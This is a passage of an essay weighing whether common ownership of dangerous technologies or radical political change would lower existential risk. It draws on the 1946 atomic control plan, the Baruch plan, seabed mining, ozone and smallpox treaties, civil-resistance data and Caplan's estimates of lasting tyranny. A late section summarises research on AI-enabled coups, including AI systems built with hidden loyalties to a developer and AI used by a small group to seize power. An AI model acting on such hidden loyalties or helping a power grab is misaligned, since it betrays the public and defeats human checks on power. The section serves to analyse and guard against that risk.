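The argument closest to Schuster and Woods's concerns is that owners capture their regulators. A firm that makes $2 billion a year from an activity could spend most of that on lobbyists, campaigns and well-paid jobs for former officials, and still profit. The public may face an expected loss of $10 billion a year, but that is $1.25 each for eight billion people, and hardly anyone will organise against it. Ending private ownership of the activity removes the profit that pays for the lobbying.

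Common ownership does not remove every interest in continuing a dangerous activity. Managers still want larger budgets, and towns still want to keep their jobs. Soviet law called state property the common property of the whole people, which made the people of Pripyat joint owners of the Chernobyl nuclear plant. They had no say in how the ministry ran it, and the authorities waited about a day and a half after the 1986 explosion to evacuate them. An independent regulator overseeing a private company might well have protected them better than joint ownership did.

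### The atomic plan of 1946

The most careful official argument for common ownership of a dangerous technology came from the United States government. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. None of them was a revolutionary. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of Monsanto, Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

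Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they first looked for a good system of inspection, but unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Their central reason was rivalry between nations. Making fuel and making bombs follow the same process for much of the way, so countries competing to develop atomic energy would fear one another's plants, and the consultants thought no system of policing could withstand that pressure. Inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what the operators intended to do with the product. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of individual scientists as well as meters and accounts.

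They also doubted that anyone able enough for this work would want it. The job would be mostly auditing and looking for bad faith, which they thought a "pathetically inadequate" motive for taking it. An agency that only policed would soon fall behind the science, and its staff could not search sensibly for a kind of factory they had never heard of. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

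They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Nobody would then have to prove what a mine was for, because any mine opened by someone other than the Authority would itself be a warning sign.

The plan was collectivist only where Barnard and colleagues thought it had to be. They classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems of making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations could stay in national or private hands under licence. They expected about half of all atomic power to be an international monopoly and the rest to be open to competition. They repeatedly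 warned against centralising more than security required.

The division between the plan's two halves depended partly on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to work in a power station but not in a bomb. The Authority would lease out this fuel, and the lease would give its staff a right to visit. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), such fuel is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. Without it, either the international half would have had to be much larger or the plan would have been less safe than it looked.

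Barnard and colleagues did not think ownership would physically stop a government from seizing a plant, since a UN guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have similar ones within reach. If common ownership failed, the fallback was an arms race with a fairly even start. That is better than a surprise attack, but it still relies on national power.

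Their argument also depended on uranium. It was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were few, which gave the Authority something definite to own. They wrongly expected that nobody would reproduce the Sun's fusion reactions in the foreseeable future, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have extended to hydrogen bombs. An engineered virus requires no similarly scarce material. Its raw materials are ordinary laboratory supplies, and a person with a sample can grow more.

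### Baruch, Gromyko and the turn to inspectors

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He wanted as little interference as possible with existing private and state enterprise. Zaidi and Dafoe read the changes as leaving mining and refining to private industry. They suspect that Baruch wanted to protect business, reduce the risk to the United States and avoid looking like a messenger for somebody else's plan.

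He added swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block, because time would be short. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant on its soil might need only 12 months. Common ownership would have put plants in countries that had none, so any host willing to seize one could have built a bomb sooner.

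Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would not destroy them in exchange for a promise. The American plan began with a survey of uranium that would have revealed Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

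Ten members of the Commission voted for the plan on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the Soviet delegation objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. A Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped it in any case.

The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about ownership, because Zaidi and Dafoe find that several causes would each have been enough to sink it. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, quotes Gromyko's later opinion that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. Better drafting or a different rule about property would not have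 changed his position.

The Soviet papers contain a hint that inspection was easier to discuss than ownership. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, though he may have meant it only as an answer to American criticism. Soviet spokesmen, by contrast, consistently attacked international ownership as a trust that the United States would dominate. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have been thorough enough to reassure Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. Ownership makes this obstacle worse, because a foreign-run mine with permanent staff is more intrusive than a visiting inspector.

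Governments eventually turned to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to put their civilian nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. States and companies still own their mines and reactors, but inspectors check the accounts, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to see whether any has gone missing.

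Safeguards have worked better than the consultants of 1946 expected, who called the outlook hopeless if nations kept the dangerous activities. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. However, much of this is due to alliances and the cost of a bomb programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of the nine keep their arsenals, which the 1946 plan was meant to prevent.

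The failures look much as they foresaw. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned its scale only after the 1991 war. Iran insisted that its enrichment was peaceful, yet by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its plants, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far beyond what a power station needs. The treaty did not ban enrichment itself, so governments had spent two decades arguing about Iran's purpose. Under an international monopoly, Iran's first centrifuge would have been a violation whatever its purpose, though someone would still have had to decide whether to respond with force.

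The 1957 Euratom treaty created common ownership on paper. The special fissile materials covered by its safeguards belong to the Community, but whoever lawfully holds them has an unlimited right to use them. Material for defence falls outside the arrangement, and France tested its first bomb in 1960 as a member. Common ownership has made little practical difference. People's safety depends on control over use, and ownership is only one way to get that control.

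### The seabed and its Enterprise

The consultants of 1946 wanted common ownership for safety, but the main motive for extending it to the ocean floor was fairness. Potato-sized lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt cover parts of the deep Pacific floor. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that a few countries with the right technology could take them all. The General Assembly responded in 1970 by declaring the seabed beyond national borders the common heritage of mankind.

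International commons vary in their legal basis. Rockström and colleagues note that lawyers have treated them as owned either by nobody or by everybody, and that their status is often ambiguous or disputed. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims without naming an owner, and a later protocol banned mining. The seabed regime comes closer to joint property. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created an International Seabed Authority to act for humanity as a whole and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise.

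The drafters found a way to supply the Enterprise with good sites. A company from a rich country had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one and reserve it for the Enterprise or a developing country. Since the applicant did not know which part it would lose, it had a reason to divide the area fairly. Richer states would also help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and companies would have to make their technology available on commercial terms.

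The Reagan administration refused to sign the Convention, and other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to bring them in. The new agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also required the Enterprise to start mining through joint ventures run on sound commercial principles, and let groups of states with major interests block decisions. Britain and Germany then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention.

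The Enterprise has never mined anything. Some of the areas set aside for developing countries have gone to subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Those governments expect fees from the company, so reserving the areas has had some value for them, but it has not produced a mine that humanity runs for its own benefit.

In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining, but the Authority missed the deadline. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead, under a 1980 American law. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general and many governments, including China's, objected that no country may license mining on the international seabed on its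 own. American officials replied that a country outside the Convention is not bound by its mining rules.

The Authority's council met that July and asked its legal commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations, but it did not adopt a mining code. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, changed its procedure to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining rights at the same time. Around forty countries want a pause or a ban until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

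In the ten-state example, one of the strongest states has declined to join the common owners and is ready to license its own laboratory. The other owners can refuse to buy the metal or take legal action against firms within their reach, but a treaty without common ownership would use the same kinds of penalties. About 170 parties share the title, but sharing it does not by itself stop an outsider that has ships.

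The seabed regime also shows that a common owner may want a risky activity to go ahead. The Authority must organise mining as well as protect the seabed, and it would collect royalties from mining to distribute. Its critics see a conflict of interest much like a private owner's. Barnard and colleagues saw it as a strength that the same people would develop atomic energy and guard against its misuse, because they would know the technology best. They were probably right about the knowledge, but a body that depends on an activity for income may be slow to conclude that the activity should stop.

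### Two successes without a common owner

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a worldwide hazard from products that private companies sold at a profit. The companies made chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and spray cans, and these gases destroyed ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments phased out the gases without taking over the companies, some of which went on to sell the substitutes.

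Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a review of Barrett's work on treaties, attributes the outcome to a combination of incentives. The health benefits were huge, the cost to industrial countries was fairly modest, and developing countries received compensation for switching. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive. This is close to the penalty in the ten-state example, and it has the advantage that firms in member countries gain when their governments shut out competitors' goods.

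Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan allowed scientists to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Because the gas drifted across the border, it could be detected without foreigners entering a factory. A secret virus laboratory, by contrast, may emit nothing detectable before it releases the virus.

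Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because a country that had eliminated the disease had to keep vaccinating as long as any other country still had it. Rich states therefore had good reason to pay for campaigns in poor ones. The Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine, the United States supplied money and staff, and the World Health Organization coordinated the work. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. No government lost any property, and none had much to gain from keeping the disease within its borders.

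Restraint was harder to achieve, and the same Soviet state secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. Officially, the virus survives in one American and one Russian laboratory. The World Health Organization inspects both but owns neither. If the danger now is that one of these governments might misuse its stock, common ownership would be a reasonable demand, although destroying both stocks would be safer still.

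Chlorofluorocarbons and smallpox were comparatively easy cases, because substitutes for the gases existed or were being developed, and nobody wanted to live with smallpox. Neither success proves that a treaty would work for an activity that promised its owner enormous profits or military dominance. The atomic plan is a closer comparison. Rivalry between states made common ownership attractive, but it also kept them from trusting one another enough to hand their uranium to a joint authority.

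This weakens the practical case for collectivism but does not refute it. An international monopoly would be the best remedy for an activity that is too useful to ban, whose purpose is hard to judge, and that depends on a scarce material or a large plant that outsiders can find. Uranium enrichment fits this description well. Training the largest AI systems may partly fit, because it requires many specialised chips, but a finished system, unlike uranium, is easy to copy. Small-scale biology fits badly. None of these cases supports common ownership of the whole economy.

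### Is common ownership fairer?

The fairness of an arrangement depends on who gains, who bears the danger and who agreed to it. If only one state can do the research in the version of the example where it is worth 12, then with no rules that state ends up 11 ahead and the other nine each lose 1. If all ten own the laboratory, each receives 1.2, loses 1 to the risk, and ends up 0.2 ahead. That is plainly fairer than letting one state keep the whole benefit while the rest bear nine tenths of the risk.

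A levy can have the same effect as common ownership. If the state with the laboratory had to pay 1.2 to each of the other nine, each of the ten would be left with 0.2. The laboratory could still belong to a private company. Common ownership has an advantage if the profits are hard to measure, because a company can move them to a subsidiary abroad. An owner with access to the books is more likely to find them, although small shareholders are often cheated too.

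The case for common ownership is stronger for things that nobody made. No firm created the metal on the ocean floor, and the first to reach it has done little to deserve more than a return on its investment and effort. But people designed, built and paid for laboratories, so taking one into common ownership raises the question of compensation. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged this question for uranium reserves and left it to later negotiators. If the compensation were generous, the present owners would keep most of their advantage in another form.

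Sharing the money also does not require the consent of the states that bear the risk. A state that receives 1.2 for bearing an average loss of 1 makes a small profit on average, but it may have good reasons to refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe at that price. A levy alone would let a rich state buy the right to endanger the others. If their shares came with votes, joint owners could vote against the research, and in that respect common ownership protects them better than money does.

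They could vote on the research without owning a share of the facility. A treaty might, for example, forbid the research unless eight of the ten states approved it, and might give the people most exposed to the risk a veto. This would be a planetary political commons without collectivism. Someone who accepts it agrees with much of Schuster and Woods's position, but can leave open who should own the facility.

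## Would radical political change raise or lower the risk?

Whether radical political change would make humanity safer depends on how high the risk is under present arrangements, how high it would be afterwards, and how much danger the transition would add. One such change would be a treaty that let the people most exposed to dangerous research veto it, which would take power from the governments and laboratories that now hold it. Someone could want that outcome and still think the attempt to reach it too dangerous.

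### A break-even calculation

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2 per cent a decade, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the century. Suppose also that a new political order would halve this to 1 per cent, but that the upheaval of creating it carries a one-off risk of 5 per cent. After *n* decades, the chance of having survived is 0.98^n without the change and 0.95 × 0.99^n with it. These are equal when *n* is about 5, so the change lowers humanity's chance of surviving to any date in the first 50 years or so, and raises it for later dates.

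Radical changes often fail to do what their supporters intended. If this one has only a 50 per cent chance of working, and otherwise leaves the risk at 2 per cent, it would take about 100 years to make up for the 5 per cent risk that humanity runs at the start either way.

| Time since the change | Survival with no change | Survival if the change is certain to work | Survival if it has a 50 per cent chance of working |
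|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 96.0% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| 50 years | 90.4% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| 100 years | 81.7% | 85.9% | 81.8% |
| 200 years | 66.8% | 77.7% | 70.6% |

The break-even dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If a failed revolution raised the risk to 3 per cent a decade instead of leaving it at 2, break-even would take about 320 years. If the transition added only 1 per cent and the change was certain to work, it would take about ten years. Revolution also looks better when compared with doing nothing than when compared with reform. If reform could safely bring the risk down to 1.5 per cent, even a revolution that was certain to work would need about a century to overtake it.

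Someone with 40 years left to live would do slightly better without the change, with a 92.2 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe instead of 91.3 per cent. But someone who cares as much about the next thousand years as about the next ten should consider 50 years of extra danger a small drawback. Longtermist concern for the far future therefore strengthens the case for radical change in this calculation, although it also makes a permanent mistake look much worse. Waiting is also worthwhile if ten years of preparation would cut the transition risk from 5 to 3 per cent, because the delay adds only about one percentage point of risk.

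Each side disputes different numbers. Schuster and Woods would dispute that the risk under capitalism stays at 2 per cent, since they expect endless growth to raise it. Karnofsky and other reformers mostly doubt that the change would work. People who fear a world state doubt the 1 per cent, because that figure must include the danger of permanent tyranny. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the 5 per cent.

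### Ownership, secrecy or rivalry

How much a political change would reduce later risk depends on what causes the risk now. If private ownership is the main cause, common ownership should help a great deal. If the main cause is rivalry between states, a world of rival socialist states would be about as dangerous as this one.

Climate change is the best evidence against capitalism. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that growth in income per person and in population had been the strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the previous decade. At least 18 countries had cut their emissions for more than ten years, many of them while their economies grew. But Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and concluded that countries were not decoupling growth from emissions nearly fast enough to meet climate targets. Corporate power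 has made matters worse. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

Governments that own oil and coal companies have not behaved much better. The Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions to the producers of fossil fuels and cement, attributes only about 31 per cent of the historical emissions it covers to investor-owned companies and the rest to state-owned companies and states. The Soviet economy had no shareholders, yet it used considerably more energy per unit of output than Western Europe's. Saito could fairly answer that Soviet planners also wanted growth, so their record doesn't test a socialism that gave it up, but it is still evidence against the belief that changing the owner is enough.

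Competition between great powers explains the risks from weapons better than ownership does. Jebari and Adler list likely causes for each of the main extinction risks, and they include this competition under nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and even natural pandemics. For severe global warming, they list free riding and lack of trust. They don't list ownership under any of the risks, though they were arguing for world governance and weren't testing socialism against capitalism.

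The arsenals fit their account. The American stockpile peaked at around 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at around 40,000 in the 1980s. American contractors profited from the arms race and lobbied for more of it, but the Soviet Union built the larger stockpile without any private contractors. Common ownership at home did not bring peace between socialist countries, which is consistent with Wells's warning against separate national socialisms. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, and China invaded Vietnam ten years later.

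But rivalry does not fully explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969, during the Cold War. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then enlarged its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax released from a military plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Both superpowers had a rival, but only the United States had a legislature and a press that could embarrass the army. As Jebari and Adler point out, though, the American nuclear weapons programme was also reckless, and it too was secret.

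Secrecy also made civilian accidents more likely. In 1983, engineers at a reactor in Lithuania noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power. Reactors at Chernobyl had the same flaw, but nobody properly warned the operators there, and in 1986 they pressed the emergency shutdown button without knowing that it could increase the reactor's power. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes similar secrecy at the plutonium plants of both superpowers. She estimates that Hanford in the United States and Mayak in the Soviet Union each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity, much of it without telling the people who lived nearby.

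The economist Bryan Caplan gives a general reason for such failures in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Under a totalitarian government, a person who warns of a coming disaster sounds like a dissenter, so people keep bad news to themselves. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan adds that such governments can be very good at tasks they take seriously and can accomplish by brute force, as when Stalin built an atomic bomb very quickly.

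Rivalry and secrecy played little part in the shrinking of the Aral Sea. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted its rivers to grow cotton, expecting the sea to shrink, and by 2007 it had lost about nine tenths of its area. Like the people of Pripyat, those in the fishing towns around the sea were joint owners only on paper, and they could do nothing to stop the planners.

These cases suggest that rivalry is the main reason states build the weapons, and that secrecy and unaccountable power make accidents and pollution worse. Ownership matters most where private firms can profit from harm and pay to prevent regulation. It may matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because companies in the same country compete to build the most capable systems even without rivalry between governments. A change that reduced rivalry and gave the public more control could therefore lower the risk whether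 or not it abolished private property, but a change of ownership alone probably would not lower it much.

### Campaigns with and without guns

The evidence about transitions comes mostly from single countries. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) set out to compare all known major campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent and recorded whether it reached its goal. Of the 323 campaigns, 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones (Stephan and Chenoweth 2009).

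They explain the difference mainly by how many people take part. Far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla band, because striking takes less training, courage and willingness to kill. Police officers and soldiers are more likely to have relatives in a large and varied crowd, and may then refuse to shoot. An armed uprising gives them a reason to stay loyal, since the rebels are trying to kill them.

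The finding has come under heavy criticism. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models and reproduced the estimates, but found that three of the estimates for nonviolence were not statistically significant on their own. The book had marked these three as significant, though a footnote explained that the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants together. In the fullest model, which covered only 134 campaigns, the result was consistent with anything from nonviolence more than halving the odds of success to multiplying them almost sixfold. However, that model holds crowd size constant, which removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure if nonviolence works by attracting crowds.

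Dworschak also thinks some failures are missing from the data, because a failed protest movement may leave hardly any record, while a failed guerrilla war leaves bodies and newspaper reports. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq had found 13 omitted campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded, though Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for inclusion. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the statistical result.

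The simple comparison is more robust than that. The success rate would fall from 53 to 26 per cent only if there were about 100 unrecorded failures for every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns. But simple percentages can also mislead because people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the international data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolence is substantially more effective. They stress that they have not shown that nonviolence backfires.

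In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables for their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They have not given up the claim. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a joint working paper from August 2026 called *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. A separate study led by Ilker Kalin found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often and more quickly, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026). It is reasonable to believe that peaceful campaigns do at least as well as armed ones, but much less reasonable to rely on their being twice as good.

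They have also become less successful. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than half the time between 1940 and 2010, as Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the figure since 2010 at under 34 per cent, and at 8 per cent for violent revolutions. Peaceful methods therefore still succeed more often than violent ones, though both succeed less often than before. Average participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in more recent campaigns. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, blames cleverer governments but also the movements themselves, which have come to depend on street protests that are easy to organise and easy to wait out.

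The danger of a transition depends as much on how many people are killed as on who wins. According to Chenoweth's figures in Peace Science Digest, mass killings occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. Even so, governments have used some lethal violence against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007.

### What comes after

The 2011 book claims that nonviolent victories lead to democracies that last longer and are less likely to slide into civil war, and Dworschak cites several later studies that link nonviolent campaigns to long-term democratisation. But a successful nonviolent campaign can still produce a bad government. The movement that overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979 was mostly nonviolent, and the theocracy that replaced him has lasted for decades.

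Most of these movements wanted a different government and left property largely alone. The twentieth-century revolutions that transferred land and industry on a large scale, in Russia, China, Vietnam and Cuba, were violent and ended in one-party rule. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that the transfers helped cause this outcome, because an attack on property and established elites provokes a counter-revolution, often with foreign help. Revolutionaries who survive it emerge with a disciplined party, a loyal army and no organised opponents, so their dictatorships last unusually long. Elected socialists avoided this path but also met resistance. In Chile, the army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973, less than three years after he took office.

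The transition with the largest effect on property also seems the most likely to end in a durable dictatorship, which counts against collectivism as a way to reduce existential risk. However, there are few cases, and most of the revolutions took place in poor countries with little experience of democracy. Saito's co-operatives and citizens' assemblies would develop gradually, and nothing in the Russian or Chinese record shows that they would also end in dictatorship.

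### From one country to the world

None of these campaigns tried to change the order of the whole world. A national movement has a definite opponent, with one army whose soldiers may change sides. A movement for a planetary commons would have to win over 193 governments, nine of them with nuclear weapons. Success in only some countries might increase the danger for a while, since a government that disarmed first would be vulnerable to those that had not.

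The collapse of the Soviet Union is perhaps the closest case. Largely peaceful movements brought down an empire with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. During the failed coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear command equipment for three days. Four of the new states had Soviet warheads on their soil, and three of them handed theirs over to Russia within a few years. The collapse went remarkably well, but one safe outcome is weak evidence of how high the risk was. People come through a 5 per cent risk safely 19 times in 20, and a 30 per cent risk 7 times in 10.

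Shifts of power between states have a worse record. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Historians dispute his choice of cases, and most predate nuclear weapons, but they are still a reason to worry about any plan that requires today's strongest states to lose a great deal of power.

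Some radical changes in sovereignty have been quite safe. In 1952, France, West Germany and four neighbours placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which regulated the industries without buying them. Jebari and Adler quote the French foreign minister Robert Schuman, who had said it would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The authority reduced rivalry at its source, by agreement, among countries that had recently been enemies. The circumstances were favourable, since Germany was defeated and occupied, and all six countries feared the Soviet Union. A planetary version would have no common enemy, but a shared authority over a few dangerous technologies would be much closer to this case than to the Russian revolution.

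### Caplan on a tyranny that lasts

Caplan worries mainly about what might happen after a transition had succeeded. The worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, but he thinks this was mostly luck rather than something inherent in them. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened because their successors no longer wanted to do what was needed to maintain them.

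He calls this the problem of succession. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by shutting out the world, but it would also shut out new ideas and fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate for centuries without any rival overtaking it. Its future leaders would also have no freer, richer countries to look at.

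| Condition | Caplan's probability of a world totalitarian government that forms within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, left to parents | 3% |
| The same technology under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number falls to one | 25% |

Caplan says that his numbers involve guesswork and are meant to make disagreements clearer. They do not come from a statistical model. He acknowledges that history offers very few cases, and that the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes count as only one because they were connected. His numbers imply that he gave a single world state at most a one in five chance of forming. Unification is by far the most important factor in his estimates, with a probability 250 times as high if the world becomes one country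 as it is if the number of countries does not fall.

The history can support either a higher or a lower estimate. Stalin's successors had a reason to end the terror regardless of foreign prosperity, since any of them might have been its next victim. The leaders of a world tyranny might soften it for the same reason. North Korea supports a higher estimate. The Kim family has managed two successions since 1948 and kept control beside a much richer South Korea, so a closed dictatorship may not need to conquer the world to last.

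To apply Caplan's figures to the earlier example, suppose a world state would cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent a decade, but has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which someone considers as bad as extinction. If the whole risk of tyranny came at the start, the world state would take about 280 years to break even. After a thousand years, the chance of having avoided both disasters would be about 27 per cent with the world state and 13 per cent without it. To reject a world state, someone who accepts Caplan's probability of tyranny would therefore also have to doubt that the other risks are that high, or that a world state would reduce them that much.

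Caplan doubts most of the doomsday worries. In a later post on his blog, Bet On It, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the volume that gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own totalitarian scenario. His chapter warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government. That is a good reason to check the worries, but it does not show that they are overblown. He also concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes a more moderate position, that bodies enforcing global safety rules could fall into totalitarian hands but that this is not particularly likely.

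### Seizing power with machines

Bostrom objected to Caplan in correspondence, which Caplan reported in a footnote. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order, in which a country that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could subjugate the others. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others.

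Recent work on AI takes Bostrom's possibility more seriously. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar begin from the fact that anyone who seized power in the past needed many other people. Soldiers had to obey and officials had to keep the state running, so they could also refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways it might happen:

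- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that are openly loyal to him.
- A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

If they are right, the mechanism behind the peaceful victories Chenoweth and Stephan documented would stop working, because protesters can appeal to a conscript who has a sister among them but not to an armed drone. AI might also solve Caplan's problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals, and institutions to enforce them, for millions of years or more, because it can be copied exactly and does not age. Caplan had imagined regimes using brain scans and genetic screening to keep sceptics out of the ruling party. He thought surveillance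 mattered less, since ordinary dissidents had never been the main danger to such regimes.

This remains a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. AI systems would have to be far more dependable than they are now before a conspirator could safely trust them with an army. Proposed safeguards include laws and design rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions. Most are reforms that existing governments and companies could adopt.

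### Lock-in without a revolution

A president or the head of an AI company could seize power in this way under present institutions, without any campaign for a world state or a planetary commons. Both radical change and the status quo therefore carry a risk of lock-in. The status quo would be safe from permanent tyranny only if existing democracies could reliably resist it.

The recent record of democracies gives some cause for doubt. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that a democracy is very unlikely to collapse in any given year. But even a small annual risk adds up over a century. Elected leaders have also been weakening freedoms in more countries since the mid-2000s, and democracies are surprisingly bad at stopping this once it begins.

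Power can also become concentrated while elections continue. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 issues. They reported that the preferences of the rich had a substantial effect on policy, while those of average citizens had almost none once they accounted for the rich and organised interest groups. Critics pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the issues, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. The study is evidence of unequal influence, but not of an oligarchy that nobody could remove. AI could make this inequality much harder to reverse if the owners of AI no longer needed other people's labour, because strikes would then give workers no leverage.

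Caplan's figure of 0.1 per cent is for a totalitarian world government, so it does not cover this possibility. An oligarchy could leave every country independent and most people comfortable while permanently excluding them from power. Many people would consider that less terrible than the totalitarianism Orwell described, but it could still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's broad definitions. Distributing power more equally before the machines arrived might prevent it, but a hurried redistribution that gave one revolutionary party control of the machines would create the same danger.

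## Why existential risk researchers avoid radical political change

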